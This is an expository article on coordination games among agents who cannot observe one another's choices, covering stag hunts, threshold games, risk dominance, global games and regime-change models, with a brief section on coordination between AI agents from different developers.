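# Coordination among independently developed agents that cannot know one another's choices

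## What problem do agents face when they cannot know what others will choose?

In a coordination problem, several agents would each do better if their choices fitted together, but each has to choose without seeing what the others choose. The agents can be people, firms or computer programs. Even when their interests don't clash, they can fail to coordinate because of strategic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what other agents will choose rather than about facts of the world. Economists and philosophers study the problem with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on more than one decision-maker. More recently, AI researchers have begun to study it in systems that different companies build and that interact once deployed.

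Suppose a storm drops a tree across a lane that two neighbours share and knocks out the phones. Moving the trunk takes two people. If both turn up on Saturday morning, the lane is clear by lunch. If only one does, that person wastes a morning they could have spent doing something useful at home. Both neighbours want the lane clear, and each knows the other does too, but neither can be sure the other will come. Even if both are determined to go, they have not agreed on a time, and nine o'clock is as good as ten as long as both pick the same hour.

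### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a number (the payoff) for how much each player values every possible combination of actions. In the games below, the players choose "at once". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that this means no player knows the others' choices when making her own. Neighbours who decide hours apart still choose at once if their phones are dead and they can't learn what the others decided.

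A best response is an action that gives a player the highest payoff she can get, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which everyone's action is a best response to everyone else's, so nobody could gain by changing only their own action. An equilibrium can serve as the solution to some games, but many games have several. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difficulty with a game called Hi-lo. Two players get 10 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they pick differently. Both picking the first is an equilibrium, but so is both picking the second, because a player who expects the other to pick the second gets 1 by doing the same and 0 otherwise. Sensible players may still both pick the first, but they would need some principle beyond the definition of Nash equilibrium to get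 there.

An agent's best response depends on what the others do, so an agent that does not know their choices cannot determine it. The equilibrium concept avoids this problem by assuming that every agent's belief about the others is correct. Levin (2006), in *Coordination and Higher Order Uncertainty*, points out that this assumption cuts short an otherwise endless regress, in which Ann's belief about Bob's action has to account for Bob's belief about Ann's action, and so on. However, agents who have never met lack correct beliefs about one another.

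### Matching and participation

The two neighbours have two problems, and the problems call for different theory.

Agents face a matching problem when many options are equally good and they must all pick the same one. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) defines the pure case for two players and n options, in which each player gets 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The game has n equilibria in which neither player randomises, one for each option, and all are worth the same. If the players ignore what the options are called, nothing distinguishes one from another. A player who picks at random matches with probability 1/n whatever the other does, and no strategy guarantees more. That is one in five with five options and one in 26 with the letters of the alphabet. To do better, the agents have to use the labels. They may find a focal point, an option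 that players choose because it stands out and each expects the others to notice that. Or they may already share a convention, an arbitrary rule that works only if everyone follows the same one, like driving on the left.

Coordinated divergence, the opposite of matching, rewards agents for choosing differently from one another, as when two search parties should cover different valleys. With two agents and n options, it has n(n − 1) equilibria, and random choice already succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n, so agents mostly fail when they are too alike and also bad at randomising.

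Agents face a participation problem when they must decide whether to join an effort that succeeds only if enough others join. The standard model is the stag hunt, a game with two equilibria, one better for everyone but risky, the other worse but safe. The story comes from Rousseau, who imagined hunters waiting for a deer, any one of whom would run off after a hare that passed within reach. In *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2004) gives each hunter a payoff of 4 for hunting stag together, 0 for hunting stag alone, and 3 for hunting hare, whatever the other hunter does. He finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat, where the worst outcome for either is to row while the other sits idle.

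In the stag hunt, a player who is confident enough that the other will cooperate wants to cooperate too, purely out of self-interest. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting no matter what the other does, so mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, and confidence in the other player does not remove the incentive to defect.

This problem also differs from matching. A note reading "nine o'clock" pinned to the fallen tree would settle the hour, since neither neighbour has any reason to prefer a different one, but neither would know whether the other was still coming.

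### The threshold game

*Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games* (Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels, 2004) reports laboratory experiments in Frankfurt and Barcelona on a participation problem called the threshold game. N players choose simultaneously between a safe option that pays X and a risky option that pays R if at least K players take it and 0 otherwise. In the experiments, R was 15 euros, X ranged from 1.50 to 15 euros, and groups had 4, 7 or 10 members. The game is meant to represent situations such as investing in a network technology, which pays off only if enough others invest too. Economists use games with the same structure to model currency crises.

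If K is at least 2 and X lies between 0 and R, the game has two equilibria in which nobody randomises. In one, everyone takes the risky option and gets R, and a player who switched alone would get only X. In the other, everyone takes the safe option and gets X, and a player who switched alone would get 0.

Take the smallest case, with two players who must both join (N = 2, K = 2), R = 15 and X = 9. One player's payoffs are then:

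| | The other takes the risky option | The other takes the safe option |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risky option | 15 | 0 |
| Take the safe option | 9 | 9 |

Write p for the probability that the player gives to success. The risky option is worth 15p on average, and the safe option is worth 9 for certain, so the risky option is worth taking when 15p ≥ 9, that is, when p is at least 0.6. She needs 60 per cent confidence. In general the cutoff is

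p ≥ X/R.

A sure payment of 3 lowers the required confidence to 20 per cent, and a sure payment of 12 raises it to 80. The formula holds for any N and K, as long as p stands for the player's belief that at least K − 1 of the other N − 1 players will join. (It also takes money at face value. A player who dislikes risk would want more than 60 per cent.)

Heinemann and colleagues also offered their subjects a lottery with the same prize, 15 euros if a die came up 3, 4, 5 or 6. The chance of winning is two thirds, above the 60 per cent at which the lottery matches a certain 9 euros on average, so someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the lottery. In the threshold game, a player has to estimate p, the chance that the other player will join, and p depends on the other player's estimate of what she will do. The other player also needs 60 per cent confidence before joining. If each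 gives the other a 50 per cent chance of joining, both play safe and collect 9 euros where they could have had 15. Neither has made an error of reasoning, since each correctly doubted that the other would join.

A larger group can make this much harder. Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they hold in common, but that a thousand people could not. With R = 15 and X = 9 as before, suppose everyone must join and a player thinks each of the others will do so independently with the same probability. With two players, that probability has to be 60 per cent to reach the cutoff. With ten players, it has to be about 94.5 per cent, because all nine others must join, and with a thousand it has to be about 99.95 per cent. The figure falls quickly if fewer people are needed. If seven of the ten are enough, it is about 65 per cent.

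That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the players choose independently. If the others reason so much alike that all of them join or none does, 60 per cent confidence that they will join is enough in a group of any size.

### When the better equilibrium is also the riskier one

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) sets out two ways to choose among equilibria. One is to pick the payoff-dominant equilibrium, which gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In the two-player game above, both players take the risky option in this equilibrium, and each gets 15 instead of 9.

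In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against an opponent equally likely to choose either action. Against such an opponent, the risky option has an expected payoff of half of 15, or 7.5, which is less than the safe option's 9. The safe equilibrium is therefore risk-dominant, and the two criteria select different equilibria, as they do whenever X is between 7.5 and 15. With X = 6 they agree, because even a player with no idea what the other will do should take the risk.

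Harsanyi and Selten's general test compares how much a player loses by being the only one to deviate from each equilibrium. A player who deviates alone loses 15 − 9 = 6 from joint risk-taking and 9 from joint safety. Multiplying the two players' losses gives 36 for joint risk-taking and 81 for joint safety. The equilibrium with the larger product, here joint safety, is risk-dominant. In symmetric games, this test always gives the same result as the 50–50 test.

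Skyrms also applies the cutoff to populations. With his payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, a hunter needs 75 per cent confidence to go after stag. In a large population where the behaviour with the higher payoff spreads, stag hunting takes over if more than 75 per cent start out hunting stag, and hare hunting takes over if fewer do, so hare hunting wins from a range of starting points three times as wide. With a little random experimentation, the population ends up spending almost all of its time hunting hare, although everyone would be better off if they all hunted stag.

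The argument for payoff dominance is that everyone can see which equilibrium everyone prefers, so each player has some reason to expect the others to aim for it. The objection is that preferring an outcome is weak evidence that a player will take the risk of aiming for it, especially if that player has the same doubt about the others. The 1988 book gave payoff dominance priority when the two criteria conflict, but Harsanyi withdrew that in 1995 in favour of risk dominance. The theory of global games, in which each player sees a slightly different noisy signal of the payoffs, provides a separate argument for the risk-dominant choice.

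People do not follow either rule exactly. Skyrms cites experiments in which stag hunting was the most common choice in the first round, even where it was risky. But Heinemann and colleagues cite work by Schmidt and others, who varied one criterion while holding the other constant. Changes in risk dominance altered what people did, while changes in the level of payoff dominance did not. These findings are compatible. Risk dominance seems to be a decent guide to how behaviour shifts when the payoffs change, but a poorer guide to what people choose at first.

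### Agents from different developers

AI systems are "independently developed" when different developers built them, with different data, training and prompts (the written instructions a system runs on), and no one agreed on a convention for them in advance. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of self-driving cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve, which have to get past one another on the same roads, and coding software such as Cursor, where agents running on different companies' large language models (LLMs) work on the same code.

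Suppose two such coding agents each maintain half of a program and cannot communicate, and a newer data format would make the program faster. If both convert their halves, each gets 15. If only one converts, the program breaks and that agent gets 0. An agent that keeps the old format and leaves a compatible fallback gets 9 whatever the other does. Like the players above, each agent therefore needs to be 60 per cent confident that the other will convert before converting its own half. If the new format also allows two date styles, the agents have a matching problem too, because both must choose the same style.

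Tests have found both kinds of failure. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one agent sees an animal and can switch on a light, and the other sees only the light and has to name the animal. Gemini 3 Pro used "on" for cat, while GPT-5.2 read "on" as dog, and each described its own choice as the usual or natural one in its written reasoning. As for participation, *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that models from four different families had a success rate of zero in a stag hunt without messages. That figure alone doesn't show whether the models doubted their partners or misread the game.

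Separately developed agents may still be similar. Ballestero and colleagues note that many AI agents rely on language models with similar training data and designs, and that some rely on the same model with minor adaptations. Independence is therefore a matter of degree. Similarity should help agents when they need to match and hurt them when they need to diverge. In the threshold game it could help or hurt, since agents that reason alike will tend to join together or stay out together, and an outsider who knows only that they are alike cannot tell which they will do.

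## How can small differences in information settle which outcome occurs?

In the two-player threshold game with R = 15 and X = 9, both players joining is an equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. This analysis assumed that the payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that both players know them exactly, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Real players usually have only an estimate of what an option is worth, and their estimates differ a little. Even these small differences can leave only one possible outcome.

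Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved that small differences in information can settle which outcome occurs in games with two players and two actions. In their "global game", the payoffs are drawn at random from a class of possible games, and each player observes them with some error. A player therefore has to consider the whole class, including games quite unlike the one she is probably in.

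### The investment game

Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of the field, open with an example from Carlsson and van Damme. Two players each decide whether to invest. One player's payoffs are:

| | The other invests | The other stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | t | t − 1 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

The state t measures how good conditions are. The two-player threshold game is the same game in different units. Compared with playing safe, a player who joins gains R − X if the other joins too and loses X if not. Dividing these payoff differences by R gives t and t − 1, where t = 1 − X/R. A safe payment of 9 corresponds to t = 0.4, and a safe payment of 6 to t = 0.6.

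Suppose first that both players know t. If t is above 1, investing is better whatever the other player does, and if t is below 0, staying out is better whatever the other player does. These ranges are called the dominance regions. For any t between 0 and 1, it is an equilibrium for both players to invest, and it is also an equilibrium for both to stay out.

Now suppose that neither player sees t. Each privately sees a signal s, which is t plus an error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Before the signals arrive, every value of t is equally likely. (A flat distribution over the whole number line is not a proper probability distribution, but this causes no trouble here, because the players only use the beliefs they hold after seeing their signals.) A player with signal s expects t to equal s on average. She expects the other player's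 signal to be near s as well, with a standard deviation of √2·σ, since two errors separate the signals. Investing is therefore worth, on average,

s − Pr(the other stays out).

She should invest if her signal is larger than the probability that the other player stays out.

### Eliminating strategies from both ends

A strategy here is a rule that gives an action for every possible signal. The argument eliminates strategies that no sensible player would follow, then strategies that make no sense once the first batch is gone, and so on.

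Suppose σ = 0.1. In the first round, a player with a signal below 0 stays out even if she is sure the other will invest, and a player with a signal above 1 invests even if she is sure the other won't.

A player who sees 0.1 would invest if she could count on the other player to invest too. But the other stays out after any signal below 0, and the chance of such a signal is about 24 per cent. Even if the other invests after every signal above 0, investing is worth at most 0.10 − 0.24 = −0.14, so she stays out. The same reasoning applies to every signal up to 0.148, where the signal equals the chance that the other player's signal is below 0. A player who sees 0.9 invests, because the other has a 24 per cent chance of seeing a signal above 1, and that is enough to make investing worthwhile.

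Each player can work out that the other has reasoned this way. With nobody investing below 0.148, a player who sees 0.2 gives at least a 36 per cent chance to the other staying out, so she stays out too. The boundaries keep moving towards each other:

| Round | Stay out below | Invest above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 |
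| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 |
| 7 | 0.426 | 0.574 |

By the fourteenth round, both boundaries are within 0.01 of 1/2.

To see why they meet there, suppose the other player invests only above some cutoff z. The best response is to invest above the signal s that solves

s = Φ((z − s)/(√2·σ)),

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. Call the solution b(z). It rises with z, and each round applies b once more to the boundaries 0 and 1. The process can stop only at a cutoff that is its own best response, where s = z. There the right-hand side is Φ(0), which is 1/2, so the only stopping point is 1/2.

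This conclusion is stronger than saying that the game has one equilibrium. The players reason through every level of beliefs about beliefs, whereas Nash equilibrium cuts that regress short. Each player need only avoid dominated strategies, know that the other avoids them, know that the other knows this, and so on.

The size of the noise affects how many rounds the argument takes but not where it ends. With σ = 0.01, the second round moves the lower boundary only to 0.027, and the cutoff is still 1/2. But with perfect information (σ = 0), both equilibria come back for every t between 0 and 1.

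Both players may stay out even when they have excellent information. Suppose σ = 0.006 and both see a signal of exactly 0.4. Each is at least 99 per cent sure that t is above 0.2, at least 99 per cent sure that the other is this sure, and so on for ten levels. Each level uses up about 0.02 of the gap between 0.2 and 0.4, so the eleventh level fails. If it were common knowledge that t exceeded 0.2, the two could invest together in equilibrium. Without that common knowledge, both stay out. Morris and Shin use a case of this kind to show that no finite number of levels is enough.

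### Why the cutoff is the risk-dominant choice

If the opponent is equally likely to invest or stay out, investing has an expected payoff of t/2 + (t − 1)/2, or t − 1/2. Investing is therefore risk-dominant when t is above 1/2, and staying out is risk-dominant when t is below 1/2. Choosing the risk-dominant action is the rule that survives elimination. In the threshold game with R = 15, the players join when X is below 7.5, as in the 50–50 test of the previous section.

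For two-player, two-action games, Carlsson and van Damme's theorem applies well beyond this example. The players' payoffs can differ, every entry in the payoff table can be uncertain, and the result does not depend on the shape of the noise. If the game has two strict equilibria, meaning that a player who deviates alone from either one would lose something, the players choose the risk-dominant one as the noise vanishes. In *Global Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Yildiz states the condition in terms of a path of games. The path starts at the actual game, and the payoffs change continuously along it until one action is better whatever the other player does. If that action is risk-dominant all along the path, it is the only one that survives elimination in the actual game when the noise is small.

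Global games give risk dominance a better foundation than it had. Harsanyi and Selten assumed a way for players to form their first guesses about one another, but in a global game the 50–50 belief follows from how the players get their information.

As Levin notes, both players would be better off if they both invested whenever t is above 0, but they do so only when t is above 1/2. Whether sensible people would also behave this way is a matter of judgement. In *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (1993), Carlsson and van Damme describe a bet that wins you $10,000 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and loses you $90,000 if the stranger declines. In units of $100,000, this is the investment game with t = 0.1. They believe many people would hesitate to accept the bet even if they could talk to the stranger first.

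### The uniform belief

A player whose signal falls exactly on the cutoff believes there is a 50 per cent chance that the other player will invest. Carlsson and van Damme's stag hunt paper extends this result to any number of players, which yields a formula for the threshold game.

Suppose N players all use the same cutoff, and one player's signal exactly equals it. The others join if their signals are more favourable than hers, so the number who join depends on where her signal ranks among the N signals. Every signal is the same state plus an independent error from the same distribution. Because every state was equally likely beforehand, she cannot infer from her signal whether her own error was high or low. Her signal is therefore equally likely to hold any of the N ranks, and the number of other players who join takes each value from 0 to N − 1 with probability 1/N. This is the uniform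 belief, which Morris and Shin call Laplacian after Laplace's rule of giving possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one.

Under the uniform belief, a player facing nine others sees a 1 in 10 chance that none of them joins, compared with 1 in 512 if each of them tossed a coin. The chances differ because the players' signals share a common part, so if her signal is too optimistic, most of the others will have seen something worse.

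In the threshold game, let the safe payment X be the amount that players observe with noise. A player who joins succeeds if at least K − 1 others do. Of the N equally likely numbers, those from K − 1 to N − 1 are enough, which makes N − K + 1 of them. At the cutoff, therefore,

Pr(success) = (N − K + 1)/N,

and players choose the risky option when

X < R(N − K + 1)/N.

With R = 15, N = 10 and K = 7, a player who joins succeeds if six, seven, eight or nine others also join. Those are four of the ten possible counts, so the cutoff is 0.4 × 15 = 6. If the safe option pays 9, all ten play safe and forgo the 15 each could have earned.

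The elimination argument starts from the fact that nobody joins after seeing a safe payment above 15. Take a player whose signal is exactly 15. At best, everyone with a lower signal joins, and since her rank is uniform, she has at most a 40 per cent chance of success. The risky option is therefore worth at most 6 to her, so she plays safe, as does anyone with a slightly lower signal. At this new boundary the rank is still uniform and the risky option is still worth at most 6, so the boundary keeps falling until it reaches 6. The same argument also works upwards from low signals. A player who would have to pay to stay out joins whatever the others do, and the boundary rises from there to 6.

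With R = 15, other group sizes and thresholds give:

| Players (N) | Needed (K) | Chance of success at the cutoff | Join if X is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1/2 | 7.50 |
| 10 | 4 | 7/10 | 10.50 |
| 10 | 7 | 4/10 | 6.00 |
| 10 | 10 | 1/10 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.015 |

The last line is consistent with Hume's pessimism about a thousand people draining a meadow. If all of them must join to win a prize of 15 euros, a safe payment of two cents is enough to stop them from joining.

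The uniform belief, that every proportion of joiners is equally likely, is accurate only for a player at the cutoff. When there is little noise, a player who sees a safe payment of 3 is almost certain that the others have also seen roughly 3 and will join. But a player who always assumed the uniform belief would make the right choice at every signal, because as her signal moves away from the cutoff, her estimate of success shifts in favor of the action she already prefers. Morris and Shin turn this into a three-step procedure: the player estimates the state from her signal, adopts the uniform belief, and takes the best action. They offer it as a shortcut for finding the equilibrium and accept that it does not fully capture the reasoning behind it. The procedure therefore predicts what a player will choose but is a poor guide to how likely she thinks success is.

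### Larger groups and rival criteria

With two players, the global-game cutoff agrees with every version of risk dominance that Carlsson and van Damme compare. With more players, the versions come apart. For R = 15, N = 10 and K = 7, their formulas give these cutoffs:

| Criterion | Belief or comparison behind it | Join if X is below |
|---|---|---|
| Güth | Loss from deviating alone, whatever the group size | 7.50 |
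| Harsanyi and Selten | Each of the others joins independently with probability 1 − X/R | about 6.36 |
| Global game | Every number of others joining is equally likely | 6.00 |
| Güth and Kalkofen | Each of the others tosses a fair coin | about 3.81 |

Carlsson and van Damme prefer their own answer because the belief behind it comes from a fully specified game, whereas the other three rest on somewhat ad hoc accounts of how players think. That is an advantage, but the answer then depends on whether the game describes the players' information correctly.

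Their own counterexample shows that a little uncertainty selects an outcome only if it is about something the players have in common, so that a player who sees a bad signal also becomes more pessimistic about what the others have seen. Suppose that Rousseau's hunters, instead of all estimating the number of hares in the forest, each have a small independent chance of a hare running past. In threshold-game terms, let all ten players be needed, with R = 15 and an ordinary safe payment of 9, and give each player an independent 5 per cent chance of being offered more than 15 to stay out. A player with the ordinary offer who expects the others to join unless tempted away gets 15 × 0.95⁹, or about 9.45, from joining. This is more than 9, so joining remains an equilibrium for players with the ordinary offer, but so does everyone playing safe.

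### Attacking a regime

Some participation problems involve crowds so large that no single member affects the outcome. In 1998, Morris and Shin published a model of speculators deciding whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a government has fixed. Other economists have since used the same structure to model bank runs and debt crises.

The simplest form of the model has a continuum of players, so many that each is a negligible share of the total. A regime of strength t falls if at least a fraction t of the players attack. Attacking costs c, a number between 0 and 1, and brings a prize of 1 if the regime falls. An attacker gets 1 − c if the regime falls and −c if it survives, and a player who does not attack gets 0. A low t now favours the risky action, which is attacking. If t is 0 or less, the regime falls without any attack, and if t is above 1, it survives even if everyone attacks.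 When everyone knows t and it lies between these limits, the regime may fall or survive, depending on what the players expect of one another.

Now let each player see a private signal s = t + σε, where ε is the player's own error and F(e) is the probability that an error is at most e. Suppose everyone attacks when their signal is at or below s*, and let t* be the strength of the strongest regime that falls. Two conditions determine s* and t*.

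The critical-mass condition is that a regime of strength t* faces exactly enough attackers to bring it down. The fraction attacking is the fraction with signals at or below s*, so

F((s* − t*)/σ) = t*.

The indifference condition is that a player whose signal is exactly s* expects to break even. The prize is 1, so her probability that the regime falls must equal the cost:

Pr(t ≤ t* | s*) = c.

For this player, t = s* − σε, so t is at or below t* exactly when her error ε is at least (s* − t*)/σ. With a flat prior, the condition becomes

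1 − F((s* − t*)/σ) = c.

The same F term appears in both conditions. Substituting t* for it gives 1 − t* = c, and therefore

t* = 1 − c.

The noise has dropped out. If attacking costs 0.6, regimes weaker than 0.4 fall and stronger ones survive.

Yildiz assumes errors spread evenly over a small interval, so the two conditions are easy to check by hand. If the errors lie between −0.05 and 0.05 and c is 0.6, the signal cutoff is 0.39. When the regime's strength is exactly 0.4, signals run from 0.35 to 0.45, and 40 per cent of them are at or below 0.39, which is just enough for the regime to fall. A player who sees 0.39 thinks the strength is between 0.34 and 0.44, so she sees a 60 per cent chance that it is 0.4 or less, which is just enough to cover her cost, c.

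The player at the cutoff again has a uniform belief about the fraction attacking. For her, (s* − t)/σ is her own error ε, so that fraction is F(ε), and any continuous random variable put through its own cumulative distribution function is uniform between 0 and 1. She therefore assigns probability 1 − t* to at least a fraction t* attacking.

In the threshold game, c corresponds to X/R and t to K/N, so t* = 1 − c means that players join when X is below R(1 − K/N). This is the limit of the earlier formula for very large groups. If 70 per cent must join for a prize of 15, the cutoff is 4.50 in a very large group and 6 in a group of ten, where each player makes up a tenth of the total.

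In the original currency model, the prize and the share of speculators needed to break the peg both vary with the state of the economy. The general condition is that the prize, multiplied by one minus the required share, equals the cost of attacking. Morris and Shin stated this condition incorrectly in their 1998 paper and credit Heinemann with the correction. The condition shows how changing one player's payoff also changes what the players expect of one another. For example, higher transaction costs make each speculator less willing to attack, and expecting the same of others makes them even less willing.

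A debt example from Morris and Shin shows that this indirect effect can outweigh the direct one. Many lenders choose at once whether to renew their loans to a project or pull out and take their collateral. A renewed loan pays 1 if the project survives and 0 if it fails. The project survives if the fraction of lenders pulling out is no more than t/10, where t has a standard normal distribution. A lender with the uniform belief renews if t/10 is larger than the value of the collateral. When the collateral is almost worthless, the project fails about half the time, and the debt is worth about 0.50 before t is known. When the collateral is worth 0.1, the project fails whenever t is below 1, which happens 84 per cent of the time, and the debt is worth only 0.24. The higher collateral protects each lender better, but it also gives all of them more reason to pull out and to fear that the others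 will.

### What the argument needs

These results rely on strategic complementarity, which means that an action never becomes less attractive as more of the others take it, as with joining in the threshold game. Bank runs do not quite satisfy this condition, because once a bank can no longer pay everyone, a longer queue leaves a smaller share for each person in it, which makes running less attractive. Morris and Shin report that Goldstein and Pauzner nonetheless proved that a bank-run model has a unique equilibrium, but had to assume uniform noise.

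There must also be dominance regions at both ends. Suppose everyone knows that the safe payment always lies between 1 and 14 while the prize is 15. Then no signal makes either action dominant, the first round eliminates nothing, and "always join" and "never join" are both equilibria. The extreme states can be very unlikely, as long as players cannot rule them out. Carlsson and van Damme call the effect of these states a "remote influence". For example, a hunter who sees few hares still worries that another hunter thinks a third hunter may have seen many.

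Finally, each player's private signal must be precise relative to the information all players share. The calculations above used a flat prior, which means the players shared no information about the state. Morris and Shin show that, as the private noise shrinks, the cutoff approaches the same value for any smooth prior that gives every state some weight. If the shared information is too precise relative to the private signals, there can again be several equilibria.

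A more basic objection is that the theory drops the unrealistic assumption that the payoffs are common knowledge, but then assumes common knowledge of the prior and of how the signals arise. Morris and Shin concede that this is hard to defend literally. They value the noisy signals mainly as a manageable way to generate rich beliefs about other people's beliefs. On that view, the cutoff of 6 requires players' doubts about one another to have roughly the pattern that such signals would produce, but it doesn't require players to know the noise distribution.

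### More players and more actions

Frankel, Morris and Pauzner (2003), in *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, extended the uniqueness result to any number of players and actions. The players may have different payoffs, and each chooses from actions ordered from low to high, such as how much to invest. They assume that a player wants to choose a higher action when others do or when the state is higher, and that the lowest action is dominant in very low states and the highest in very high ones. As the noise in the signals vanishes, only one combination of strategies survives elimination. In it, players choose higher actions after higher signals, and at almost every state their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the game in which everyone knows that state.

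The exact distribution of the noise can affect which equilibrium survives, even when there is very little noise. Morris and Shin report one example with two players and four actions, and another with one large speculator and many small ones. In the second, the outcome depends on whether the large speculator or the small ones have better information. To predict the outcome of such a game, an observer would need details of the players' errors that nobody is likely to have measured.

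The threshold game avoids this difficulty. In games with two actions and identical payoffs for every player, the selected action is the best response to the uniform belief, whatever the noise looks like and even when some players are much better informed than others. Morris and Shin give an example with three players, two of whom have far more accurate signals than the third. None of the three holds the uniform belief at the cutoff, because the two well-informed players nearly always see the same thing. But as the noise vanishes, all three cutoffs converge on the value that the uniform belief would give.

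## When does the global-game prediction hold?

The regime-change calculation above used a flat prior, so the players had no shared information about the regime's strength. Real speculators do share information, such as newspaper reports. A public signal, which all players know they have all received, helps each player both estimate the regime's strength and predict what the others will do. Morris and Shin give the example of financial markets that react strongly when a central banker repeats a well-known policy. The statement contains little news about the economy, but every trader learns what all the others have just heard. If public information is precise enough, the game again has several equilibria.

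### How much shared information is too much

*Crises and Prices* (Angeletos and Werning, 2006) gives the exact condition for normally distributed signals and credits it to Morris and Shin. As before, a regime of strength t falls if at least a fraction t of the players attack, attacking costs c, and the prize is 1. Each player sees a private signal s, equal to t plus an error with standard deviation σ_s. Everyone sees the same public signal z, equal to t plus an error with standard deviation σ_z. The precisions of the two signals are τ_s = 1/σ_s² and τ_z = 1/σ_z².

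The critical-mass condition is unchanged. A regime of strength t* faces just enough attackers when

Φ(√τ_s·(s* − t*)) = t*.

The indifference condition changes, because the player at the cutoff now averages her two signals, weighting each by its precision. She breaks even when

Pr(t ≤ t* | s*, z) = c.

Solving the first equation for s* and substituting it into the second gives

Φ⁻¹(t*) = k(t* − z) + √(1 + τ_z/τ_s)·Φ⁻¹(1 − c), where k = τ_z/√τ_s.

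The right-hand side is a straight line in t* with slope k. The left-hand side is a curve that climbs from minus infinity to plus infinity as t* goes from 0 to 1. It is flattest at t* = 1/2, where its slope is √(2π), or about 2.507. If k is no larger than that, the line is never steeper than the curve, and the two cross exactly once. If k is larger, they cross three times for some values of z. The equilibrium is therefore unique for every public signal if and only if

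τ_z/√τ_s ≤ √(2π).

In terms of standard deviations, σ_s can be at most 2.507 times σ_z².

Suppose attacking costs 0.6, the public signal has a standard deviation of 0.2, and it comes out at 0.4. The private error can then be at most about 0.1. One case on each side of that limit gives:

| Private error σ_s | k | Regimes that fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.25 | Those weaker than 0.394 |
| 0.2 | 5 | Those weaker than 0.011, 0.443 or 0.996, depending on the equilibrium |

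In the first case, the answer is close to the 0.4 that the flat prior gave. In the second, almost any regime between 0 and 1 may fall or survive. In the most cautious equilibrium, players attack only after private signals below −0.45, and a player whose own signal is 0.4 gives an attack a 0.3 per cent chance of success. In the most aggressive one, players attack after any signal below 1.52, and the same player, with the same information about the regime, is almost certain that an attack will succeed.

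A public signal has this effect because it changes what players believe about their rank. With a flat prior, a player thinks her signal is equally likely to hold any rank, whatever its value. But a player who privately sees 1.52 when the public signal is 0.4 concludes that her signal is probably too high and that nearly everyone else saw a lower one. Players with lower signals attack, so she thinks it more likely than not that over 99 per cent of players will attack. That makes attacking just worthwhile for her, even though she estimates the regime's strength at about 0.96. A higher private signal therefore makes both the regime look stronger and the attack look larger. The first effect is always larger when private signals are precise, so only one cutoff leaves a player indifferent. If public information is too precise, the second effect is larger over part of the range, and there are several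 such cutoffs.

### Information that the players create

The condition treats the public signal's precision as fixed while private signals improve. Angeletos and Werning object that players often create public information themselves. In their model, speculators first trade an asset whose dividend equals t, and the market price then serves as the public signal. The supply of the asset is random, so the price does not reveal t exactly. Traders with better private information trade on it more heavily, which makes the price follow t more closely. The error in the price is

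σ_p = γ·σ_ε·σ_s²,

where γ measures the traders' aversion to risk and σ_ε the size of the supply shocks.

Halving the private error cuts the price's error to a quarter and multiplies k by eight. With γ and σ_ε both equal to 1, a private error of 1 gives k = 1 and a unique equilibrium, while a private error of 0.5 gives k = 8 and several equilibria. Shrinking the private noise guarantees a single outcome when the public signal is fixed, but here it brings back both extremes, one in which every regime between 0 and 1 falls and one in which all of them survive.

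No market is needed for this. Angeletos and Werning reach a similar result when everyone sees a noisy measure of how many others are attacking, as depositors might from news reports of a bank run. (Taken literally, this conflicts with the assumption that players choose at once. They defend it as a simplified version of a game in which some players move slightly later than others.)

Their result depends on how the information reaches the public. For several equilibria to survive as private noise vanishes, the precision of the public signal must grow faster than the square root of the private precision. If the asset's dividend also depends on things unrelated to the regime, the price may always contain some error, and the equilibrium is then unique again once private signals are precise enough.

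### Policies and hidden defenders

A government can also reveal what it knows by trying to protect itself. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan showed in 2006 that such a policy can bring back several equilibria, and Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, works through an example. The policymaker knows t and can raise the cost of attacking from c to r, at a cost to itself of ½(r − c)². If r did not depend on t, the game would have one equilibrium, in which regimes weaker than 1 − r fall. But a policymaker raises r only if it expects to survive, so players who see the increase can infer that the regime is not among the weakest. They can then rule out that anyone has seen a signal low enough to make attacking dominant. The elimination argument depends on that possibility, and without it there can be an equilibrium in which nobody attacks.

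Suppose c is 0.6, private errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, and players expect a threatened policymaker to raise the cost to 0.9. Regimes with strength below 0.045 fall. Those between 0.045 and about 0.134 survive by raising the cost, and stronger ones survive without raising it. If players instead expect an increase to 0.7, only regimes with strength below 0.005 fall. Each expected policy supports its own equilibrium, and the strongest regime that falls can have a strength anywhere from just above 0 to 0.4. The prediction would stay unique only if the policymaker chose r without knowing t, or committed to it beforehand.

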